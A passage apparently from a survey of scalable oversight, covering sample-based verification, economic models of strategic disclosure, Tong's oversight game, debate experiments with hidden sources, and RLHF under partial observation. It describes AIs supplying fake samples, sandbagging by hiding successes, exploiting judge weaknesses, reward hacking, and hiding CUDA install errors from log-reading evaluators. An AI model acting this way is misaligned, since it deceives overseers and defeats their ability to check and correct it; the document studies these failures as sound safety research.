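All these savings assume that the overseer's samples come from the source and that the AI didn't choose them. If the AI supplies all the samples, it can send what the overseer would have seen if the claim were true. The total variation distance between what the overseer sees when the claim is true and when it is false is then 0, which leaves the overseer in the same position as with last week's table.

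The guessing game fails more obviously. An AI that supplied the user questions will recognise them and win every round, even if users ask exactly what is in the test set. The same happens if the overseer picks the questions honestly but the AI has a log of every conversation. The overseer needs questions that the AI has never seen.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that because their protocol needs so few samples, the AI could commit to its whole dataset in advance and then reveal a few randomly chosen entries. The commitment stops the AI from changing the entries later, as the fingerprint of a list of answers does, but it doesn't show that the dataset came from the source.

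Whether an overseer can manage with no samples at all is an open question. One proposal is to use real samples in only some rounds and disguise the other rounds so that the AI can't tell the difference. An AI that wants the overseer to accept its answers would then do best to answer as if every round were real. This would lower the average number of samples, but it relies on the AI wanting its answers accepted.

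### When the source has changed

Samples also go out of date. Let τ be the total variation distance between the source when the overseer drew its samples and the source today. A rule's loss is its probability of making a mistake, so it can change by at most τ, and so can the lowest loss in the class. A rule that was within ε of the best is therefore within ε + 2τ of the best today. If ε is 5 percentage points and τ is 3, the guarantee weakens to 11 points. The overseer can't estimate τ from the old samples alone.

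Old samples can also make the overseer reject a true claim. In the guessing game, suppose the AI knows today's users but the overseer's questions date from before a change of τ = 0.2. An honest AI's accuracy may then fall from 90% to as low as 80%, which would lower its chance of getting at least 16 of 20 questions right from 96% to 63%.

An AI can prove that the source has changed a great deal using only a few fresh samples, by playing the guessing game with old cases in place of the test set. Even with the AI's help, the overseer needs many more samples to confirm that the source has stayed the same, on the order of a thousand for a source with a million equally common outcomes.

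## What experts with private facts can be made to reveal

An overseer can hold an AI to account whatever the AI wants if it has its own samples. Without any evidence of its own, it may still learn something from an expert if it knows what the expert wants. Economists have studied this second situation since around 1980. In their models, the listener usually reasons perfectly and has unlimited time but lacks facts that the speaker has, so the gap is purely informational.

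The two-worlds bound describes an AI in the false world that says everything it would say in the true one. A real expert may not want to do this, or may be unable to because the true world contains a proof that the false one lacks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two approaches that match these cases, one in which experts can say anything and one in which they can withhold information but can't lie.

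### Cheap talk

Suppose an AI has inspected a machine and knows how many hours of repair it needs. The overseer has to budget the hours but knows only that the figure lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to budget exactly the right number, while the AI wants ten more than that. The AI can report any figure without penalty, and the overseer can't check it. Economists call such reports *cheap talk*.

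An exact report can't work here. If the overseer believed it, the AI would add ten hours to the true figure. If the overseer then subtracted ten, the AI would add twenty.

Vaguer reports can work. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. Suppose the AI can say "small job", meaning under 30 hours, or "large job", meaning over 30, and each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual budget and the budget it wants.

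1. The overseer budgets the middle of the range it hears, which is 15 hours or 65.
2. An AI that finds a 30-hour job wants 40 hours. That is exactly halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which word it uses.
3. For any smaller job the AI prefers a budget of 15, and for any larger one it prefers 65. It therefore has no reason to misreport.

For each amount of disagreement, the table gives the finest set of ranges that the AI will report honestly. The last column gives the overseer's root-mean-square error.

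| Extra hours the AI wants | Ranges it can report | Overseer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact figure | 0 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 8 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 13 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 18 hours |
| 25 or more | 1, so it conveys nothing | 29 hours |

A disagreement of two hours leaves the overseer with an error of eight hours, because the overseer would no longer believe a precise report from the AI. The AI is also worse off, since the budgets it gets are further from the ones it wants. Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that before the expert learns the truth both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. They also prove that the listener does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' interests grow closer. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem itself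 was correct.

Cheap talk always has another equilibrium, even when the overseer and the AI want exactly the same thing. In it, the overseer ignores the AI, so the AI has no reason to say anything meaningful.

Many claims in oversight are harder to elicit truthfully than the repair budget, because the AI may want the same decision whatever the truth is. An AI that always wants its route approved will say whatever is most persuasive whether or not the bridge is open, so the overseer learns nothing from what it says, as in the two-worlds bound.

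### Evidence that an expert can hide but not forge

Now suppose an expert is selling a product whose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The expert has a certificate that proves the quality and can show it or say nothing, but can't alter it. The expert wants the overseer to rate the product as highly as possible.

- Suppose the overseer reads silence as average quality, which is 3. Experts with a 5 or a 4 do better by showing their certificates.
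- Only qualities 1, 2 and 3 now stay silent, so silence suggests an average of 2. The expert with a 3 shows the certificate.
- That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the expert with a 2 shows it too.
- Silence now means 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Being vague doesn't help the expert either. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label truthfully says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven".

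In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and whose pay rises with sales.

1. The salesman can always reveal everything. Whatever he chooses to report must therefore make the buyer expect at least the quality that the full data would show.
2. A rational buyer's expectations are right on average over all the data the salesman might have.
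3. If the buyer's expectation is never below what the full data would show, and the two are equal on average, they must be equal every time.

So the buyer learns everything that matters to the purchase. The argument assumes that the buyer draws the worst conclusion consistent with each report. It also rules out buyers who decide to ignore the salesman altogether, a response Milgrom considers unreasonable when the salesman offers precise information.

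### Where unravelling stops

The chain breaks if the expert might not have any evidence. Suppose there are 100 experts, 20 at each quality from 1 to 5, and half the experts at each quality hold a certificate. The 50 without one stay silent, and their average quality is 3. If the 20 who hold certificates for quality 1 or 2 also stay silent, the average over all 70 silent experts is about 2.6. An expert with a certificate for 3 or higher still gains by showing it, but those with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, because the overseer can't tell them from experts without certificates. If 90 of the 100 hold certificates, only those with a certificate for 1 hide it, and the overseer rates silent experts at about 1.7.

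Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", so an expert who withholds evidence can't pass for one who has none. Milgrom suggested dropping this assumption but didn't pursue the idea. The assumption matters a great deal when the evidence is bad news that few experts have. If few reviewers find a bug in a program, most honest reports mention no bugs, and a report from a reviewer who found one and left it out looks the same.

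Unravelling can also stop for other reasons:

- **Showing the evidence is costly.** If it costs the expert 0.75 of a quality point, the chain above stops before quality 2, because showing a 2 is worth only 1.25 and silence is worth 1.5.
- **The listener can't follow the evidence.** Grossman notes that a doctor who wanted to explain his research on ulcers to a patient might first have to teach four years of medical school.
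- **The listener takes silence at face value.** Experts with a 1 or a 2 then pass as a 3.
- **The listener doesn't know what the expert wants.** It then can't tell which reading of the silence is the worst one.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if an overseer has time for only ten of 100 test results, a program that passes ten tests can look identical to one that passes 90. If the overseer picks the ten tests at random, the program that passes only ten of the 100 will pass every selected test less than once in a trillion attempts.

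In Grossman's model, a seller whose quality claims buyers can't check can still offer a warranty on something that everyone can observe later, such as whether a car breaks down. Buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality, so every seller ends up offering a full one. The warranty therefore makes buyers indifferent to quality without revealing it. A company could similarly insure its customers against an AI's mistakes, and they would still not know how often the AI makes them. Compensation is also worth little for harm that money can't repair.

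### Rival experts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied whether competition between interested parties, such as opposing sides in court, brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can verify their claims. If the listener is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. If the listener is neither sophisticated nor well informed, competition generally isn't enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the listener is trying to serve the parties' welfare.

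Experts with opposing interests can reveal enough for a naive judge to decide correctly. Suppose both lawyers in a compensation claim know all the facts and can prove them, and the judge bases the award on whatever evidence they have shown. If the evidence so far supports $40,000 but the full evidence supports $60,000, the claimant's lawyer will produce the rest, and if the full evidence supports only $25,000, the insurer's lawyer will. The lawyers stop adding evidence only when the award is the one the full evidence supports, so the judge doesn't have to know what was missing.

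Two experts with the same interest give the judge no such protection. If both work for firms that sell the same hazardous chemical, neither gains by mentioning the hazard.

Unlike the lawyers, most experts cannot prove everything. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study several informed parties who speak in turn to a decision maker and can prove only some of their claims. They looked for inference rules that lead to the truth even if the decision maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the decision maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, "surprisingly little provability" is enough. An earlier version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), showed that full revelation is possible with very limited provability and weak assumptions about what the parties want. Their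 examples include trials, lobbying and political debates.

The delivery route illustrates how an overseer can judge a claim correctly with little proof. Alice says that the bridge is open, but she can't prove it. Bob wants to stop the van if the bridge is closed, and on those days he can produce the road authority's signed notice. The overseer accepts Alice's claim unless Bob shows the notice, and is right every day, because Bob would have shown the notice if the bridge were closed. If Bob finds the notice on only 80% of the days when the bridge is closed, the overseer accepts a false claim on the other 20% of those days.

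Debate theorems rely on a similar rivalry, but they concern how many facts the judge has to look up. In the bridge case, the judge has very little to look up, and the outcome depends on whether a proof of the closure exists and whether Bob can find it.

### An AI that knows an action is harmful

In all these models, an expert keeps quiet because it wants something different from the listener. Tong shows that an AI can let harm happen even when it and the human want the same thing. In the oversight game, the AI knows whether its proposal is harmful, and the human knows what she wants. Each round works as follows.

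1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The AI chooses to *play*, which means going ahead, or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*, which determines what happens if the AI asks.
3. If the AI plays, the action goes ahead and she can't stop it. If the AI asks and she has chosen to trust, it also goes ahead. If the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee, she can stop it.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. In Tong's units, a safe grab has an average payoff of 430 and a hazardous one has a payoff of −840. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and overseeing doesn't reduce it.

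The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her on average, and she chooses to trust. The robot knows that asking would lose 100 and change nothing, so it goes ahead. The stack then has a 70% chance of toppling.

If the two had agreed that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard, the operator would know that a question meant a hazard and could stop the grab. The robot can't be sure that she would want to, because some operators might value speed enough to accept the risk. If it puts the chance that she would want to stop at 50%, the agreement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more per round than always going ahead.

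With the agreement, asking about a hazard is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would want to stop. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare hazards are. Without the agreement, the operator oversees only if she thinks the chance of a hazard is above about 34% (430/1,270). The avoidable harm occurs when the robot's estimate is above 12% and hers is 34% or less, because the robot knows about the danger and does nothing.

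An operator without the agreement can learn from accidents. In the warehouse, a hazardous grab topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, and a safe grab never does, so one accident is enough to reveal the hazard. Learning is slower when the outcomes are harder to interpret. Tong shows that the average number of harmful actions before the operator starts to oversee is at least L/η, where L is how much her log odds of a hazard must rise and η is the average rise per action. If she starts out thinking a hazard is 10% likely and each outcome raises her log odds by 0.1 on average, she will see at least 15 harmful actions on average before she steps in.

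The robot can shorten this by asking whenever it detects a hazard, even though the operator will trust it the first time. If she knows that it asks only about hazards, she will oversee from the next round on. The drawbacks are the penalty for asking and one hazardous grab. This policy is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop is above 12% divided by a discount factor for future rounds, or about 13% when the factor is 0.9. Tong leaves open the best policy over many rounds and what happens when one round changes the physical situation in the next.

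### Motives and provable facts in trained systems

Tong's robot withholds nothing for its own benefit, because it and the human share one reward in the game. An AI that wanted its proposals to go ahead would have no reason to keep the agreement. The operator would never find out from its questions, because she can check an action only if the robot asks. An overseer who doubts the AI's motives therefore needs a way to intervene without being asked.

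The other models also work only if the overseer knows what the expert wants. A salesman's commission makes his preferences fairly clear. AI developers choose what to reward in training, but that doesn't determine what the resulting system will pursue. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues had to assume that training would make the AI try the strategies that earn high rewards. If the overseer is wrong about the expert's motives, scepticism can mislead them. Suppose an AI hides its successes because it wants to look less capable than it is, so that its developers won't restrict it. An overseer who took its silence as a sign of failure would underestimate it, as it intended.

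Developers can try to create a conflict between two AIs by rewarding one only when the other loses. But Lipman and Seppi's result assumes the conflict is real, and Chen and colleagues' doubts about debaters' incentives apply here too. An overseer could plant false claims to see whether the second AI exposes them, but an AI that passes this test might still not expose a claim that both AIs prefer to hide.

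Unravelling may occur even if an AI doesn't reason about what its silence implies. If training scores silence as the worst case, an AI that learns from its scores has a reason to disclose. The same scores penalise an AI that has no evidence to disclose, which gives it a reason to fabricate some if it can. Scoring silence harshly is therefore safer when the AI can't alter the evidence.

Milgrom's assumptions are easier to meet with an AI than with a salesman in one respect. An overseer that runs the AI can record every file it opens and every message it receives, so the overseer can often tell whether the AI had evidence to disclose. The record doesn't cover what the AI learned in training or what it inferred from the files.

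## Experiments with judges who cannot read the source

Economic models assume that listeners reason perfectly. To find out how real judges cope with missing facts, researchers have given a picture or a story to two debaters and kept it from the judge. Some of these judges did far better than they could have done alone. In the most successful designs, the judge could tell that particular pieces of the source were genuine.

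### Debates over a hidden picture

In their 2018 debate experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on a few randomly chosen bright pixels from each image. The debaters needed no training because, before each move, a search program played out 10,000 continuations and scored them with the judge itself. This gave the debaters nearly exact information about what would persuade the judge.

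The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over which debater moved first.

| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit in advance | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

When the liar has to name a digit, the judge chooses between only two digits, while the judge with random pixels chooses among ten. Part of the gain comes from this easier task. The last column is a closer comparison, because the judge again chooses among ten digits and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. Debate still adds 15 points with six pixels and about 12 with four.

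The kind of evidence debaters could show also mattered. They could reveal only bright pixels, and the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. An honest debater could have refuted a false claim of 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow it.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. The researchers played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they left formal experiments to later work.

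### Debates over a hidden story

Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people write the arguments, first in one round and then in two, and neither format made judges significantly more accurate. Those judges could read the text, but only for a short time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, the judge could not read the story. Two people who had read it argued for their assigned answers and quoted passages. Between turns the judge could state their current belief, ask questions and make requests. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

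*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, lists the 2023 team's explanations for doing better than Parrish and colleagues. In the 2023 experiment, the judge decided when the debate ended, could question the debaters and had no access to the story, which widened the gap between judge and debaters. Since all of these changed at once, the comparison can't show which mattered.

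Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained the result with language models as debaters. The judge chose between two answers, one of them correct, to hard questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words for the whole transcript. In the final phase, 21 trained people made 953 judgments.

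| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People in the debate condition did nearly as well as people who had read the story. However, the 89% accuracy for readers comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better than that on the questions selected for the debate study. People were also better at telling when they were right. When Khan and colleagues dropped static-debate judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debates.

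The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancy, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. If this pattern held for stronger systems, training AIs to win debates would help an overseer, while training them to persuade without an opponent would mislead the overseer.

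The debaters in these experiments were 2023 models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues found that wrong verdicts in debates most often resulted from a weak argument by the honest side, usually a badly chosen quotation. This suggests that better debaters would have raised the judges' accuracy further.

### How marked quotations help the judge

Khan and colleagues' judges relied on a simple program that checked quotations:

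1. A debater marks a piece of text as a quotation from the story.
2. The program searches the story for exactly those words.
3. If it finds them, it labels the quotation as verified. Otherwise it labels it as unverified.
4. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations.

Suppose the question is whether the pilot caused the crash. One debater correctly claims that he confesses on the last page, and the other claims that the last page clears him. Without the program, the judge would hear two coherent stories and could only pick the one that sounded more plausible. With it, the honest debater can quote the confession, and the dishonest one cannot make up a passage that clears the pilot.

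The judge can't read the whole story but can confirm that a quoted passage appears in it. This gets the judge past the two-worlds bound, because a dishonest debater can't fake a verified quotation. The check is like the telephone call to the bank about one payment, except that the debaters choose which passage to check.

Khan and colleagues say their results hold only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater on the wrong side could invent an alternative narrative, and the judge would have no way to find out.

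A verified quotation proves only that the words appear in the story. The character who speaks them may be lying, or the next paragraph may contradict them. In consultancy, nobody has a reason to point this out, and judges most often erred by failing to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote the next paragraph, so a second debater counters selective quotation much as a rival expert counters selective disclosure.

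The limit on length makes the choice of passages important. Even if a transcript contained only quotations, 900 words would cover less than a fifth of a typical story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that, in Khan and colleagues' additional results, judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the checked passages and little from the reasoning about them. The debaters were still needed to find those passages, but the result makes the experiment weaker evidence that a judge can follow and weigh an argument between stronger AIs.

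### Tasks with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about five million calls to language models. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked their quotations as before. Five covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science, with no hidden text, and the ninth combined pictures and text that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in the main experiments, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

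Debate beat consultancy in general, though the judges' results against answering alone depended on the kind of task:

| Judge | Hidden article: debate against answering alone | No hidden text: debate against answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

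On the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself. Even a weak model did better with the full text than with the passages the debaters selected.

Two of the nine tasks used the same source of very hard science questions. In one, the debaters received an expert's explanation of the answer that the judge couldn't see, and in the other nobody received one. Because the explanation contains the solution, it makes the debaters better informed and also gives them something to quote, so comparing the two tasks can't separate these effects.

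The judge's mistakes on tasks without hidden text show a different weakness. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, 12 of them on logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and in one of them no judge could have decided correctly without verified outside information.

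Kenton and colleagues stress that they only prompted existing models to argue and did not train them through debate. Those models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. The study used no human judges.

### Debates in which the judge can see the answer

Two studies from 2026 used tasks with no hidden source. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge a problem and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The judge had all the information it needed, so its gap was computational by the unlimited-time test. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

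One model proposed and defended an answer, and a *critic*, a second copy of the same model, said whether it agreed. The baseline was the same set-up without the critic, which is a fairer form of consultancy than the one in the QuALITY experiments because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

They measured the judge with *macro-F1*, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything when most answers are right would score well on plain accuracy but not on macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, among its correct verdicts in the transcripts they reviewed.

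| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

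The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two failing pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony.

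A good objection on these tasks is close to a certificate, because the critic can name an input on which the program gives the wrong output and the judge can trace the program on that input. Further rounds of rebuttal after the critic's first message added no measurable improvement. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

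In all five pairs, either both conditions held or both failed, so the results cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis for this reason, and note that they measured verdicts, not the behaviour of models trained on those verdicts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested factual claims with no source to quote from. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements, and judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The human experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, and about half of those in each condition began with a mistaken general belief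 about the subject.

The table shows single judges. The language models in it received no instruction to hold a particular belief beforehand.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

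Accuracy among people who heard from a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The human gain from debate is encouraging but modest. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, and with about a hundred people in each condition, the margin of error on its 57.6% is around ten points. The best human result, 65.3%, came from small groups voting after the debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence.

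Like the judges of the QuALITY stories, these judges lacked facts, but they also could not confirm anything the debaters said. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% with verified quotations. The tasks, judges and debaters all differ, so the quotations can't account for the whole difference, but the lower figure here is what we would expect from their warning about invented narratives. People may still have improved because some false statements fit badly with what they already knew, or because a model trained to be honest argues less convincingly for a falsehood.

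Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. Most of the relevant facts were probably in the language models' training data, which left little room for improvement. The paper's stated limitations are that the strongest judges were not much weaker than the debaters, the task involved no long chains of reasoning, and no outside experts had checked the statements.

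The same paper summarises two other experiments from 2026 that trained models with debate instead of only prompting them. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. They found less of it with debate training than with a standard method that uses an AI's feedback.

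### What counts as a fair baseline

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges scored 28 points higher with debate than with no help. The judges with no help had seen none of the story, so the difference combines the effect of hearing an argument with the effect of receiving information about the story.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. They think consultancy is a poor remedy, because showing that debate beats it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

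Kenton and colleagues also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. On the tasks where judges could not read the article, the AI chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with a debate in which one side also chose its answer. But when the AI chose the wrong answer, judges caught the mistake far more often in the debate.

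The ranking therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that in consultancy a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 10% of wrong ones, while in debate the judge accepts 85% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 88% of the time, the judge's accuracy is about 85% with consultancy and 82% with debate. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy is about 53% with consultancy and 73% with debate. Experiments with today's mostly truthful models will favour methods that lead judges to trust the AI, but the results are weak evidence of how well either method protects against a deceptive AI.

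Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider the extreme case of a judge who believes whatever the AI says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

They propose to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth. Run the procedure once with the AI arguing for the true answer, and let p₁ be the probability the judge then gives that answer. Run it again with the AI arguing for the false answer, and let p₀ be the probability the judge gives that one. The *agent score difference* is

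log p₁ − log p₀.

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, however honest the AI already is. If the judge hears nothing, the difference depends only on the judge's prior beliefs, so an unaided judge can serve as a baseline even when the source is hidden.

In their small demonstration, a weak judge answered 100 school mathematics problems, and some of the stronger models had a calculator. They used a version of the score equal to 2(p₁ − p₀), which can be at most 2. The judge scored 1.24 on its own and about 1.4 after a debate in which both sides spoke at once, which correspond to giving the true answer probabilities of about 81% and 85%. Consultancy, in which the judge asks an AI questions, scored only about 0.3, so it left the judge worse off than having no help.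 They describe the experiment as demonstrative, and it depends on models being able to imitate a liar reasonably well on request.

The new score shows whether a procedure rewards honesty, but not why. A procedure that gave the judge the whole story would score very well. Measuring what the arguments contribute requires a baseline that gives the judge the same amount of information without them. The 2018 image debate had one, in which the judge saw as many pixels as in a debate, but chosen at random. For stories, the equivalent would be real passages of the same length, chosen at random or by someone with no side to defend.

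There is also a reasonable case for the simpler comparison, which measures accuracy with and without debate. An overseer who can't read the source sees quotations only if somebody supplies them. If a debate puts the decisive passages in front of the overseer, the improvement is real, however much of it comes from the arguments. A company deciding whether to use debate needs to know how accurate its reviewers will be with and without it, but a researcher predicting how debate will work with far more capable AIs needs to know how much of the improvement comes from the quotations and how much from the arguments.

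### Whether a hidden story can stand in for a stronger AI

Using extra information as a substitute for better reasoning, as Irving and colleagues did, has advantages. Researchers know the right answers, can recruit people as judges, and can control exactly what the judge lacks. They can also compare the result with how the same judge does after reading the source. Some future gaps between AIs and overseers will also be largely informational, for example when an AI has read every document in a company and its supervisor has read only a few.

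The main objection to these experiments is that the judge could understand the hidden story if it were allowed to read it. Khan and colleagues' language-model judge answered 92.5% of questions correctly when given the text, so its difficulty was almost entirely lack of access. An overseer of a much more capable AI may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The judges who made logical errors even after a debater had shown them the flaw are closer to that situation, and Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text results did little to predict how those judges would perform.

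Kenton and colleagues raise a second doubt about QuALITY in particular. Extra rounds of debate made no difference on this task, which suggests that judges could decide from the opening statements alone. If so, the task barely tests whether a debater can expose the flaws in its opponent's case, which is what debate is for. They also think overseers of superhuman AI may have nothing like a program that verifies quotations.

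Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to the source is only one way an AI can be stronger than its judge. They expect useful debates to rest on evidence the judge can check, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. They are less sure about knowledge a model has absorbed in training, which it often can't cite and no particular tool can easily verify.

That last problem also affects ordinary informational gaps. A hidden story is a good model of a doctor with a long patient file, because both involve a fixed record that a program can search. But it is a poor model of cases where a patient told the AI about a bad reaction and nobody wrote it down. Two debaters could argue about that conversation, but a quotation checker would have no text to search.

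## Training on feedback from an overseer who sees only part of what happened

An overseer who lacks facts can misjudge an AI's work. If developers then train the AI on those judgments, the AI learns which mistakes the overseer tends to make.

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of behaviours, developers fit a reward model that predicts which one people prefer, and training pushes the AI towards behaviour the reward model scores highly. People can judge behaviour only by what they believe happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that ChatGPT's users rate answers without seeing the web pages the system read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to train on those ratings.

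### What the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues describe the evaluator with a belief B(s | o), the probability that the evaluator gives to a full sequence of events s after seeing only the observations o. If G(s) is the true value of the sequence, the evaluator judges o by its average value under that belief:

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all sequences s.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues prove that when a given sequence of states always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, the return the evaluator expects given those observations, rather than the true return G.

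In one example, an AI installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on Nvidia's chips. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and a working CUDA installation adds 10 more. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. The evaluator reads only a log. The AI can run the CUDA installation with a command that discards error messages. If that installation fails, the log is the same as if the AI had installed the drivers and stopped.

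Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI hid a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the AI | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

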